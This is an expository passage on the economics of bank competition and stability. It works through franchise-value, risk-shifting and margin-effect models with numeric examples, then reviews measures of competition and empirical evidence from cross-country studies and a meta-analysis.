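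Jie Gan used two measures of a thrift's risk, the share of its assets invested directly in property and its brokered deposits. The property stakes were small, but thrifts that held them had often also lent heavily to the same projects. Thrifts could attract brokered deposits only by paying high rates, so they had to find risky, high-yielding investments to cover the cost.

| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of US, 1984 | Rest of US, 1987 |
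|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investments | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Texas thrifts also came to differ more in their use of brokered deposits. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened from about 12% of assets to 24%, while in the rest of the country it stayed just under 3%.

In cities, thrifts with lower franchise value were more likely to add risk. The result was clear for property investments but weaker for brokered deposits. In rural areas, which had seen less overbuilding and seem to have escaped the crash, franchise value made no detectable difference.

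Jie Gan's last test avoids some of the problems with Q. It compares the slope of risk against franchise value in normal years with the slope in the crisis. Franchise value here means the profitability predicted for each thrift from its number of local rivals, its past earnings and other characteristics. The slope is negative if thrifts with more to lose take less risk. Measurement flaws may distort either estimate, but if they distort both equally, subtracting one slope from the other removes the error.

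In 1986 and 1987, the slope for property investments became more negative by 0.647, or by 0.597 after adjusting for how heavily thrifts had borrowed. A thrift with predicted profits one percentage point lower thus held about 0.6 points more of its assets in property than the usual relationship would suggest. The slope for brokered deposits changed by −0.782, or by −2.300 after the same adjustment. Only the −0.597 change is statistically significant at the 5% level. The −0.647 and −2.300 changes are significant at the 10% level, and the −0.782 change could easily be due to chance.

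This is good evidence that franchise value matters in a crisis, but the effect looks small compared with the total increase in risk. Predicted profits varied little among surviving thrifts, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.36 percentage points. A thrift with predicted profits that far below average would have held about 0.2 percentage points more of its assets in property than an average thrift, while the average holding across Texas rose by 1.3 points.

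The thrifts that failed also had about the same predicted profits as those that survived. Jie Gan suggests this is because regulators kept many insolvent thrifts open, so failure was a poor guide to which thrifts had taken the most risk. Some of the apparent effect of competition may also be due to worse local property crashes. The places with the most thrifts tended to be big cities, where developers had built the most, and the comparison does not separately allow for how far property prices fell in each city.

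### How much was competition to blame?

Thrifts first lost money on old mortgages, which did not require recklessness. Those losses alone would have cost far less than the crisis eventually did. Akerlof and Romer looked at mutual thrifts, which legally belong to their depositors and so have no shareholders who could profit from gambling or looting. If every thrift had cost as much per dollar of assets as the mutual ones did, the total would have been just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars. The actual total was about $140 billion, so more than half of the cost probably came from how shareholder-owned thrifts behaved after 1982.

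Mutual thrifts and thrifts with shareholders had the same regulator, and both had to compete for deposits once the interest-rate ceilings were gone. But only 8.1% of the mutuals failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 26.8% of the thrifts with shareholders, so competition and wider lending powers cannot explain the crisis without the owners' incentives. Weak supervision is also a necessary part of the explanation. Savings banks held similar mortgages and made similar losses, but most of them answered to the FDIC, which limited their activities while it waited for interest rates to fall. The FDIC spent about $7 billion rescuing them from 1981 to 1986. At the same rate, rescuing the thrift industry, which was four times as large, would have cost $28 billion.

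Competition did contribute. The end of the rate ceilings reduced the rents a careful thrift could expect, and regulators licensed almost 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986. Jie Gan found that Texas thrifts that opened after 1984 took significantly more risk than older ones. That fits the franchise-value hypothesis, since a new firm has little to lose, but lenient rules may also have attracted owners who wanted to take risks from the start.

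Some of the competition came from insolvent thrifts. Those that were gambling, or needed cash to stay open, bid up interest rates on deposits for everyone else. In the late 1980s even sound banks and thrifts in Texas had to pay savers at least half a percentage point more than they otherwise would have, which the industry called the Texas premium. According to the FDIC, the premium peaked in mid-1987 and fell as regulators dealt with the worst cases, and by the end of 1989 Texas banks were paying only 0.08 percentage points more than banks elsewhere. By leaving insolvent thrifts open, the government had reduced their solvent rivals' profits, which gave those rivals less reason to be careful.

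## Models in which competition for deposits leads to gambling, 2000 to 2004

Around 2000, economists built models in which solvent banks bid up each other's deposit rates, much as insolvent thrifts had done to their competitors in Texas in the late 1980s. Each bank can attract savers by offering slightly more interest, but together the banks bid away the future profits that gave them a reason to be careful. In the best-known model, Hellmann and colleagues (2000) worked out the highest deposit rate a bank can pay before gambling becomes more profitable than prudence.

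### The no-gambling condition

For each unit of deposits, the bank in the model also invests an amount k of its owners' capital. It can buy a prudent asset that returns α, or a gamble that returns γ with probability θ. A value of α = 1.08 means that an investment of 1 pays back 1.08. The gamble pays more than the prudent asset if it succeeds, but less on average. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its savers and the regulator closes it. Savers have deposit insurance, so they care only about r, the amount the bank promises them per unit deposited. Capital costs the owners ρ per unit.

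A prudent bank's yearly profit per unit of deposits is

m = α(1 + k) − ρk − r.

A gambling bank repays savers only if the gamble succeeds, but its owners bear the cost of their capital either way. Its expected profit is

g = θ[γ(1 + k) − r] − ρk.

Let δ be the value today of a unit of profit next year. If the bank is always prudent, its present and future profits are worth V = m ÷ (1 − δ). Gambling this year adds g − m to expected profit, but brings a chance 1 − θ of losing everything from next year onwards, which is worth δV. The bank stays prudent if

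g − m ≤ (1 − θ)δV.

The left side works out to (1 − θ)r − (1 + k)(α − θγ). Substituting this and the value of V, then dividing by 1 − θ, gives

r − (1 + k)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [α(1 + k) − ρk − r].

Multiplying by 1 − δ and moving every r to the left gives the no-gambling condition:

r ≤ (1 − δ)(1 + k)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δ[α(1 + k) − ρk].

The right side is a weighted average. Owners who care only about this year have δ = 0, so only the first term matters. As δ approaches 1, the limit approaches everything the bank earns after paying for its capital, because very patient owners would not risk even a small permanent profit for one year's gain.

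Suppose the bank has no capital, the prudent asset earns 8%, and the gamble earns 14% nine times in ten. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 1.08 = 1.026, so the bank will choose the prudent asset if it pays savers no more than 2.6%. The table gives the owners' profits on deposits of 100.

| Rate paid to savers | Profit this year if prudent | Expected profit this year if gambling | Worth to owners if always prudent | Worth to owners if always gambling |
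|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 6.0 | 10.8 | 60.0 | 56.8 |
| 2.6% | 5.4 | 10.3 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 4.0% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

Gambling brings in more this year at every rate. Prudence wins at 2% only because the bank has enough future profit to lose.

### How competition breaks the limit

The rate banks pay depends on how readily savers switch between them. If an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest brings a bank about 3% more deposits, prudent banks in the example would bid the rate up to about 4.5%. That is far above the limit, so they would gamble instead. A successful gamble earns 14%, so gambling banks can afford to bid higher still and would end up paying about 10.3%. Prudent banks could not match that rate because their assets earn only 8%.

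This bidding mostly moves deposits from one bank to another and creates little new saving. Hellmann and colleagues expect liberalisation to make savers much more willing to switch banks but to have at most a modest effect on total saving.

Banks may start gambling before new competitors arrive. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz point out in *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization* (1999) that franchise value depends on expected profits, so it falls as soon as a government announces that it will open the market. They recommend that regulators tighten some rules before relaxing them. A temporarily lower ceiling on deposit rates would replace some of the lost profit, and a ban on dividends would make banks use that profit to build capital.

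### Two effects of capital requirements

A higher capital requirement encourages caution by making owners put in more of their own money. But in this model capital costs more than the prudent asset earns, so it also reduces profits in every future year, which lowers the franchise value.

When k rises by one unit, the limit on the deposit rate changes by

(1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) − δ(ρ − α).

If capital costs 12% a year and regulators require 10 of capital for every 100 of deposits, the limit rises only from 2.6% to about 2.8%. Having more money at risk raises it by 0.54 percentage points, but the loss of franchise value lowers it by 0.36. If capital costs 15%, the loss of franchise value is the larger effect and the limit falls to about 2.5%, so the requirement makes gambling more attractive at any given deposit rate. The same happens at a cost of 12% if the owners are more patient, with δ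 above about 0.93.

These results depend on capital being expensive. Hellmann and colleagues argue that if it weren't, regulators could stop banks from gambling by requiring them to hold enough capital. They add that a binding requirement raises the price of capital, because every bank then needs more of it.

A large enough capital requirement stops the gambling, but it may have to be very large. In the example with 12% capital, the rate that prudent banks would pay falls to the no-gambling limit when capital reaches about 34% of deposits. Even that is too little, because a bank that plans to gamble can offer a higher rate, draw savers from its rivals and gamble with much more money. Removing that temptation takes capital of about 53% of deposits, if savers respond equally strongly at all rates. Savers would then earn only about 2.5%.

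### The case for deposit-rate ceilings

A ceiling of 2.6% would keep the same banks prudent with no capital. Savers would earn slightly more than under the 53% requirement, and banks would make 5.4 on every 100 of deposits instead of 3.4. Hellmann and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, whenever regulators rely on capital requirements alone, some combination of a ceiling and a lower requirement would make banks better off without hurting savers or the insurer. Limiting the number of banks does not work as well, because each remaining bank can still gain by outbidding the others.

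Hellmann and colleagues accept that the American ceilings worked badly, because banks spent some of the profit on competing in other ways and inflation rose above the ceilings. They also accept that a lower capital requirement could hurt borrowers if it left banks with less money to lend.

They therefore suggest a ceiling that prudent banks would never reach. Suppose the banks in the example must hold capital equal to 40% of deposits. Prudent banks would pay depositors about 3.0%, while a bank planning to gamble would want to pay 6.3%. A ceiling of 3.2% would stop the gambler from growing without affecting anyone else. To keep up with inflation, regulators could set the ceiling at a fixed margin above the interest rate on government debt of the same maturity. They would still have to choose the margin well, since too high a ceiling would not stop the gambler.

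### Who pays for the capital

In 2004 the economist Rafael Repullo questioned whether capital requirements reduce franchise value. In his model, banks are spread around a circle and savers prefer one nearby. A bank's profit margin depends on how many banks there are and how much savers mind travelling. If a new requirement adds 0.4 to the cost of every 100 of deposits, all the banks cut their deposit rates by 0.4 percentage points. Savers gain nothing by switching banks, so the banks' margins and franchise values stay the same. The requirement still makes banks more cautious because they have more of their own money at risk, and a high enough requirement can prevent gambling without a ceiling on deposit rates.

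The disagreement is partly about whether to hold the deposit rate fixed. Hellmann and colleagues describe how capital requirements affect franchise value at a given deposit rate. Once the market rate adjusts in the example above, a 10% requirement lowers it from about 4.5% to 4.1%, so savers bear nearly all the cost. Repullo's result therefore weakens the claim that capital rules can backfire, but not the complaint that they are expensive. He found that savers could avoid this cost if regulators required extra capital only from banks that held the risky asset. Regulators would have to recognise the gamble to do this, and Hellmann and colleagues assume they cannot do so in advance.

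### What changes with the insurance

Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, examine how whether competition for deposits leads banks to gamble depends on who bears the loss when a bank fails. Their model has two banks and lasts a single period, so neither bank has future profits to protect. The available portfolios all earn the same average return but differ in risk. A bank failure also imposes a cost on outsiders, for example by disrupting payments or weakening confidence in other banks.

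| Who bears the loss | Risk the banks choose | Rules that may be needed if competition is intense and failures are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured savers who can see the risk | No gain from taking more | A ceiling on deposit rates |
| Uninsured savers who cannot see the risk | The maximum | A ceiling and limits on risky assets |
| An insurer that charges every bank the same rate | The maximum | A ceiling and limits on risky assets |
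| An insurer that charges a fair price after seeing the bank's assets | No gain from taking more | A ceiling or a limit on deposits |

Uninsured savers who can see the risk demand a higher rate from a riskier bank. The higher rate exactly offsets what the bank's owners would have gained from limited liability. A fair insurance premium has the same effect, but only if the insurer sets it after the bank has chosen its assets. If the insurer sets the premium beforehand, the bank then has an incentive to take as much risk as it can.

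When every bank pays the same charge, even a monopoly chooses the riskiest assets. Market power therefore does not make banks' lending safer in this model, but it lowers deposit rates, which makes failure less likely. Matutes and Vives acknowledge that future profits would probably make the banks more conservative. Their result is a useful check on the franchise-value argument because it separates the effect of a wide margin this year from the effect of having later profits to lose.

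They also conclude that capital requirements alone are unlikely to control risk when competition is intense and insurance does not depend on risk. If a bank has capital of 8 and must fund at least 8% of its assets with capital, it can take at most 92 in deposits. This limits the bank's size, but it can still put all 100 into the riskiest assets available.

Under perfect competition, deposit rates are too high whenever a bank's failure costs outsiders anything. Some market power can offset this by keeping rates down, but too much leaves savers with too little interest. The best amount of competition therefore depends on the size of the external loss. Even fair, risk-based insurance does not correct for that loss, because the premium covers what the insurer pays depositors but not the harm to everyone else.

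### What changes with the number of banks

Allen and Gale (2004), in *Competition and Financial Stability*, use several models, one of which links risk directly to the number of banks. In a simple version of that model, a loan that pays S if it succeeds has probability p = 1 − S/M of succeeding, where M is a constant, so loans that promise more are less likely to succeed. The deposit rate r rises in proportion to the total deposits that all N banks collect.

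If a bank chooses slightly riskier loans, it gains p on average for each extra unit of S, but loses (S − r)/M because success becomes less likely. It stops where the two are equal:

p = (S − r)/M.

The chance of success is therefore proportional to the bank's margin, S − r. In this version competition reduces the margin to r/N, and solving the equations gives

p = 1/(N + 2).

The loans succeed one time in three with one bank, one in four with two, and one in twelve with ten. These chances are unrealistically low because the assumptions are so simple, but in the model, more banks mean thinner margins and riskier loans. Even the monopoly takes too much risk, since the loans with the highest average return succeed half the time.

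Allen and Gale warn against treating this as a general law. They found that results vary across models and that competition sometimes increases stability. They also argue that perfect stability may not be desirable, since preventing every failure can cost more than the failures would.

### Who chooses the risk

The effect of competition can depend heavily on the form of the gamble. In the model of Hellmann and colleagues, the gamble either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success does not depend on the deposit rate. A later paper, *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping 2014), allows for a range of returns. Paying savers more then makes a bank more likely to fail even if its assets stay the same, and its owners may choose safer assets to protect their remaining profits. Competition can therefore make banks lend more carefully and still cause more of them to fail, because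 the thinner margin raises the risk of failure more than the extra care reduces it.

Arping keeps the other models' assumption that the bank itself controls how risky its assets are. Hellmann and colleagues let the bank choose between two investments, while Arping lets it decide how closely to monitor its loans. None of the models allows for borrowers who take bigger risks when the bank charges them more interest.

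## Models in which competition for loans makes banks safer, 2005 to 2010

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, added such borrowers to Allen and Gale's model and got the opposite prediction, that banks become riskier as their markets become more concentrated.

A bank with few rivals can charge more for its loans. A borrower who pays more interest keeps less if the project succeeds, and so has less to lose by choosing a riskier one. The reasoning is the same as in the franchise-value argument, but here the borrower has the profits to protect, and competition among banks increases them. The idea that high interest rates make borrowers riskier was already well known from a 1981 paper by Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss.

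In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, an earlier version of the paper, De Nicolo and Boyd (2003) argued that the older theory had led regulators to encourage mergers in response to instability. If borrowers choose how much risk to take, such mergers could make banks less safe.

### The borrower's problem

A borrower takes a loan of 1 and owes R if the project succeeds. If it fails, there is nothing to repay the loan with, and limited liability protects the borrower from any further claim. The borrower can choose among projects that pay S when they succeed. Projects with a higher S have a lower chance of success, p(S), and the bank cannot see which one the borrower has picked. The borrower chooses S to maximise

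p(S) × (S − R).

At the best choice, the gain from a slightly higher payoff equals the loss from a slightly lower chance of getting it:

p(S) = −p′(S) × (S − R),

where p′(S), a negative number, is the rate at which the chance of success changes as S rises. A higher R shrinks the right side, because the borrower now keeps less of a success. The borrower therefore moves to a riskier project.

For a simple case, let p(S) = 4 × (1.52 − S), for payoffs between 1.27 and 1.52. The project that pays 1.27 is certain to succeed, and one that pays 1.52 never does. The borrower's best choice is then halfway between R and 1.52, which gives

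p = 2 × (1.52 − R).

Each percentage point added to the loan rate lowers the chance that the borrower's project succeeds by two percentage points. At 7% the borrower picks a project with a 90% chance of success, and at 12% one with an 80% chance. The table compares those two projects for a loan of 100.

| | Safer project | Riskier project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 80% |
| Payoff if it succeeds | 129.5 | 132 |
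| Average payoff | 116.6 | 105.6 |
| Borrower's average gain at a 7% loan rate | 20.25 | 20.00 |
| Borrower's average gain at a 12% loan rate | 15.75 | 16.00 |

The riskier project is much worse on average, but most of the difference falls on the bank's side. The bank collects 89.6 on average at 12%, compared with 96.3 at 7%. Its owners may still prefer the higher rate. If the bank has no capital and pays 2% on insured deposits, charging 12% gives the owners an 80% chance of making 10, or 8 on average. Charging 7% gives them a 90% chance of making 5, or 4.5 on average.

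### From loan rates to the number of banks

Competition limits how much banks can charge. Suppose that savers always get 2%, and that borrowers want fewer loans as the rate rises, until at 52% no project would leave them anything and they stop borrowing. Measure total lending, X, in units that make R = 1.52 − X. The chance of success is then 2X, and a bank that lends x earns, on average,

2X × (0.5 − X) × x.

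Each of N identical banks chooses x, taking its rivals' lending as given. The solution is X = 0.5 × (N + 1)/(N + 2), so

R = 1.02 + 0.5/(N + 2),

and the chance that a loan fails is 1/(N + 2). With three banks the loan rate is 12% and one loan in five fails. With eight banks the rate is 7% and one in ten fails. In the simple version of Allen and Gale's model, 1/(N + 2) was the chance that loans succeed. So exact a mirror image comes from the numbers chosen here, but the change of direction does not. Boyd and de Nicoló proved that in their own model, where banks compete for deposits as well as loans, risk always falls as the number of banks rises.

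Banks in the model understand how borrowers will react to the interest rate. In the example, a monopolist that ignored this reaction would charge 27%, and half its loans would fail. A monopolist that allows for it charges about 19%, and a third of its loans fail. This failure rate is still far higher than in a market with eight banks, because the monopolist accepts some extra failures in return for a wider margin on the loans that succeed.

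But the monopolist in the example has no future profits to lose. Suppose instead that a monopoly bank that survives also keeps a franchise worth twice the profit it makes in a good year at the 19% rate. If all its loans succeed or fail together, it would now charge only about 10%, and its chance of failure would drop from 33% to about 16%. The franchise-value argument therefore still applies, because the borrower's behaviour gives a bank with a valuable franchise a reason to keep its loan rates down, which works against the temptation to use its market power.

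### When fewer banks do not mean riskier loans

The 2005 argument needs two links to hold: fewer banks must mean dearer loans, and dearer loans must mean riskier banks. Either can break.

Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, model banks that can buy safe government bonds as well as lend. A bank with few rivals may then make no loans at all, even though borrowers would pay the rate it asks. At that rate, borrowers would choose such risky projects that the bank would probably fail and lose the profit it makes by paying savers less than the bonds earn. A monopoly bank that holds only bonds keeps that profit and never fails.

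When banks can hold bonds as well as loans, more competition makes them safer only once there are enough banks that all of them lend and could fail. Boyd and colleagues also found that beyond some point, banks shift from bonds to loans as competition grows, but the loans become safer by enough to outweigh the risk added by this shift.

Market power might not raise loan rates either. *Bank Competition and Loan Market Risk Taking*, a master's essay by Brown (2014), suggests that a dominant bank may hold its rates down to discourage new rivals, or that a merger may cut a bank's costs enough to keep its loans cheap. More banks could even mean higher rates. *Banking Competition and Stability* (Freixas and Ma, 2014) mentions a type of model in which a bad borrower who can apply to many banks is more likely to find one that will lend. Banks then have to charge everyone more to cover the extra losses.

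### The margin effect

In 2010 David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo raised a different objection. They accepted that cheaper loans are safer, but pointed out that the interest from good loans also pays for the losses on bad ones. When competition lowers loan rates, fewer borrowers default (the risk-shifting effect), but the bank collects less interest from those who repay (the margin effect).

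Whether competition makes banks safer depends on how closely borrowers' fortunes are linked. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, the state of the economy affects all of a bank's loans, but each borrower also has their own good or bad luck. Some loans fail in most years, and many fail in a bad year.

Suppose a bank with no capital lends 100 and owes its savers 102. It recovers 50 from every 100 of failed loans. If it charges i% and a share x of its loans fail, it receives (1 − x)(100 + i) + 50x, so it can repay its savers as long as

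x ≤ (i − 2)/(i + 50).

Suppose an average of 1% of loans fail when the loan rate is 3%, and this share rises by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of interest.

| Loan rate | Average share of loans that fail | Largest share the bank can survive | Second figure as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (many banks) | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 9% (several banks) | 4% | 11.9% | 3.0 |
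| 25% (very few banks) | 12% | 30.7% | 2.6 |

A recession that multiplied defaults by 2.8 would bankrupt the banks that charge 3% and 25%, but not the one that charges 9%. The bank that charges 3% has the safest loans but almost no margin to cover losses on them. The bank that charges 25% has a wide margin, but its borrowers take so much risk that the margin would not cover its losses.

Failure risk in this example is U-shaped in the number of banks. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that this shape is typical of their model. The first competitors to enter a monopoly market make banks safer, because the improvement in borrowers' behaviour outweighs the effect of lower margins. Later entrants make banks riskier, because margins shrink towards zero while some loans still fail. If that is right, opening a highly concentrated market and adding rivals to a crowded one could have opposite effects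 on bank safety.

Boyd and de Nicoló's model has no margin effect because all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together. When they all fail, the bank in the example recovers 50 and owes 102, whether it charged 3% or 25%. When they all succeed, either rate brings in enough to repay the 102. The bank's chance of failure therefore equals the chance that a loan fails, which is 1%, 4% or 12%, and competition always makes the bank safer.

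At the other extreme, if each borrower's luck were independent, a bank with very many loans would lose almost exactly the average share every year. All three banks in the table could cover that loss and would never fail. Capital matters for the same reason that margins do. Freixas and Ma note that if all loans fail together and return nothing, a bank would need capital at least equal to its entire lending to survive.

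Real loan books fall somewhere between these extremes, so the margin effect is hard to dismiss. It also differs from the franchise-value argument, because a wide margin makes the bank safer by covering losses, even if its owners never think about the future.

### When banks choose their borrowers

Although borrowers decide what to do with the money, banks choose who gets it, what collateral to require and how closely to monitor the loan. Wolf Wagner showed in 2010 that if banks have this kind of control too, competition for loans can make them riskier after all.

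Suppose a bank can lend to a cautious firm or an adventurous one. It has insured deposits and no capital, so its owners get nothing if the loan fails. The adventurous firm will pay a slightly higher interest rate. Then a rival forces the bank to cut both loan rates by 4 percentage points. Both firms take less risk in response, as Boyd and de Nicoló would expect.

| | Cautious firm | Adventurous firm |
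|---|---|---|
| Before: chance that the loan fails | 10% | 20% |
| Before: bank's profit if it is repaid | 11 | 12 |
| Before: bank's average profit | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| After: chance that the loan fails | 6% | 16% |
| After: bank's profit if it is repaid | 7 | 8 |
| After: bank's average profit | 6.6 | 6.7 |

When the rival arrives, the bank switches from lending to the cautious firm to lending to the adventurous one. The bank's chance of failure rises from 10% to 16%, even though each firm has become safer. A failed loan now costs the bank's owners a profit of 7 instead of 11, so an extra 1 of profit is enough to make lending to the adventurous firm worthwhile.

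This can happen only if the bank can tell the two kinds of firm apart and has riskier firms to switch to. Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Capital regulation, bank competition, and financial stability*, also let both banks and firms shift risk, and found that competition could push banks' risk in either direction. Capital requirements could therefore raise or lower risk too. For example, a rule that makes lending more expensive may give the bank's owners more to lose but also raise the interest its borrowers pay.

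The effect of competition thus depends on who chooses the risk and on whether the bank's margins can absorb losses. The Texas thrifts that bought stakes in property projects chose the risk themselves, so Boyd and de Nicoló's model describes them poorly. It fits better when a bank lends to small firms whose plans it cannot observe, and one event, such as the closure of a town's main employer, would ruin most of them at once.

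### Safer loans in weaker banks

A bank that holds safer loans may decide it needs less capital. Suppose it expects to lose at most $8 on every $100 of loans in a severe recession, and holds $8 of capital to cover the loss. If competition makes its borrowers more cautious and the maximum expected loss falls to $5, the bank can borrow more and cut its capital to $5. It is then as likely to fail as before, even though its loans are safer.

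Freixas and Ma built a model in which banks choose how much to borrow in this way. Competition can make these banks more or less likely to become insolvent, depending on their market power and how they fund themselves. It can also make a bank more vulnerable to a run, in which creditors demand their money early and force the bank to sell loans at a discount. If the bank cannot change how much it borrows, competition always increases this danger, because lower profits leave less to cover the losses on those sales.

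In Arping's model of competition for deposits, banks can also be weaker even when their loans are safer. A bank with wide margins can check its loans less carefully and still make a profit, so competition that narrows its margins can make it more careful. But competition also reduces franchise value, which leaves the bank with less to lose if it fails, so the bank may become either more careful or less.

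Suppose a bank's income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400, and it owes its savers 100. It fails if its income is below 100, which happens 25% of the time. Competition then increases the amount it owes from 100 to 110. The bank monitors its loans more closely, which raises its maximum possible income to 420, but its chance of failure still rises to 110/420, or about 26%.

Lower capital can also make banks more likely to fail. In Arping's model, very profitable banks build up capital to protect their future profits, while banks in highly competitive markets hold as little as regulators allow. A regulator who looked only at loan quality could therefore see an improvement after opening a market and wrongly conclude that the banks had become less likely to fail.

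## Data on bank competition and failures, 2003 to 2026

Since the early 2000s, economists have published dozens of studies testing whether competition makes banks safer or riskier. On average, these studies find almost no relationship. But most of them compare countries or banks that differ in many ways besides competition, and their measures of competition can contradict one another. Two studies instead use quirks of American law that made some markets easier for rivals to enter. Both found that established banks took more risk in those markets.

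### Concentration, market power and ease of entry

Concentration is the share of a market held by its largest banks, while market power is a bank's ability to keep its prices above its costs. Ease of entry depends on how much it would cost a new bank to open. A market with few banks often, but not always, has high prices and high barriers to entry.

In the 1970s the United States had thousands of banks, so national concentration was low. But Corbae and Levine (2019) point out in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* that laws keeping banks out of each other's territory gave many of them a local monopoly. States then removed those laws, and many banks merged. From 2000 to 2015 the five largest banks' share of American bank assets grew by more than 60%. A researcher who measured competition by national concentration would therefore wrongly conclude that it was strongest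 when the law protected banks from it.

The opposite mistake is possible too. A town's only bank may charge low rates because another bank could easily open across the street.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The largest banks' share of assets or deposits | It ignores rivals that could enter, and national figures hide local monopolies |
| Lerner index | The gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of price | High interest on risky loans can look like market power |
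| H-statistic | How far banks' revenue rises when their costs rise | It assumes that the market has settled into equilibrium |
| Legal barriers to entry | Who may open or buy a bank, and at what cost | A change in the law may affect banks in other ways too |

Suppose two banks each have a marginal cost of 4.5 per 100 of assets. One makes safe loans and earns 6, so its Lerner index is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25. The other makes risky loans and earns 8, so its index is 3.5 ÷ 8 = 0.44. The extra 2 may only cover the second bank's expected loan losses, but it makes the bank appear to have much more market power.

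The H-statistic measures competition by how much banks' revenue changes when their costs rise. If wages, rents and deposit rates all rise by 10%, banks under perfect competition eventually pass on the whole increase, so their revenue also rises by 10% and H is 1. A monopolist already charges its most profitable price. If higher costs lead it to raise that price, it loses enough customers that its revenue falls, and H is negative. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015) warn in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* that this reasoning fails if the market is still adjusting.

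Researchers also disagree about how to measure stability. Some count national banking crises, while others use bad loans or the failures of individual banks. A popular choice is the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets.

If a bank earns 1% on its assets, has capital of 7% and has a standard deviation of returns of 1%, its Z-score is 8. This means its return would have to fall eight standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital. If the bank then raises its prices and earns 2%, its Z-score rises to 9 and its Lerner index also rises, although its loans are the same. The wider margin makes the bank safer, as in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, but a correlation between these two measures is poor evidence that banks with market power choose to be careful.

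### Comparisons between countries

*Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, 2006) covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking systems had fewer systemic crises, which seems to support the franchise-value hypothesis. But crises were also less likely in countries with lower barriers to entry and fewer restrictions on what banks could do. If concentration prevented crises by protecting banks' profits, barriers to entry should have made them less likely too.

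In *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2005), the same three economists suggest that concentration is a proxy for diversified lending rather than weak competition. Concentrated systems tend to have larger banks that spread their lending more widely, so a slump in one region or industry is less likely to ruin them. If so, a country could have the benefits of concentration without protecting its banks from new rivals.

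*Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* (Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck, 2006) was the first comparison of its kind to use a direct measure of competitive behaviour, the H-statistic. It covered banks in 38 countries from 1980 to 2003. More competitive systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one, even after controlling for concentration and regulation. These findings favour the competition-stability view.

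The result has not held up well. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?*, reproduced it exactly with the original data. But when they used current versions of the same variables, the link between the H-statistic and stability was no longer significant at the 5% level. Countries revise their statistics, and because systemic crises are rare, these revisions can strongly affect a comparison of a few dozen countries.

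Comparisons of individual banks have many more observations. Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss found that banks with more market power may hold riskier loans but also have more capital to cover the losses. Corbae and Levine count this 2009 paper among those in which market power makes banks more stable. Freixas and Ma model the reverse case, in which competition can leave banks with safer loans and less capital. Both sides can therefore find support in the same banks, depending on whether they look at the loans or at the chance of failure.

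Reviewers disagree on how to classify some of the evidence. Corbae and Levine list a 2006 paper by Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal among the studies that support the competition-stability view, as one would expect from its authors' theory. Havránek and Žigraiová cite the same paper for the finding that banks fail more often in competitive systems.

Competition also seems to increase risk most in countries where deposit insurance is generous, where the law limits banks to a narrow range of activities, and where lenders share information about borrowers. The deposit insurance result fits the franchise-value argument well. Shared information may matter because it lets rivals identify a bank's best customers, so competition removes more of the bank's rents.

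### The average of 598 estimates

Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies published between 2003 and 2014. Since the studies used different units, they converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which shows how closely competition and stability move together once a study has controlled for other factors. The formula is

r = t ÷ √(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. For example, an estimate with t = 2 from about 1,000 observations gives r = 0.06. That is enough for statistical significance, but competition would account for only about 0.4% of the remaining differences in stability.

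A positive r means more competition is associated with more stability. The average r was −0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.023. For developed countries alone, the average was 0.020, also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Havránek and Žigraiová then checked for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals leave out results they find unconvincing. Small samples produce imprecise estimates, which should scatter evenly above and below the true effect. If they skew to one side, researchers or journals have probably left out results on the other. In this literature, the imprecise estimates were skewed towards showing that competition is harmful. Correcting for the bias raised the average estimate to between about 0.01 and 0.09, depending on the method. Most of these corrected averages are still very small, and they suggest at most a slight benefit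 from competition.

An average near zero could mean that competition has little effect on stability, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel out, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo's U-shaped relationship would allow. Havránek and Žigraiová acknowledge that the data and methods may be too weak to detect the effect.

Their results show that the choice of measure influences the answer. Studies tended to be more favourable to competition if they used the H-statistic or measured stability by whether a crisis had occurred, and less favourable if they had more data. So regulators would learn little from a new study that added one more correlation to the 598, unless it had a better way to separate the effect of competition from other influences.

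### When states opened their borders

Cause and effect are hard to establish by comparing countries. Stable markets may attract new banks, and better regulation may bring both stability and more competition. In either case, competition would appear to make banks safer even if it did not.

The economists Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin tried to avoid this problem by using the end of American restrictions on interstate banking. States began letting in banks from other states in 1982, often through agreements with particular neighbours. They did so at different times and in no consistent order, until a federal law removed most of the remaining barriers in 1995.

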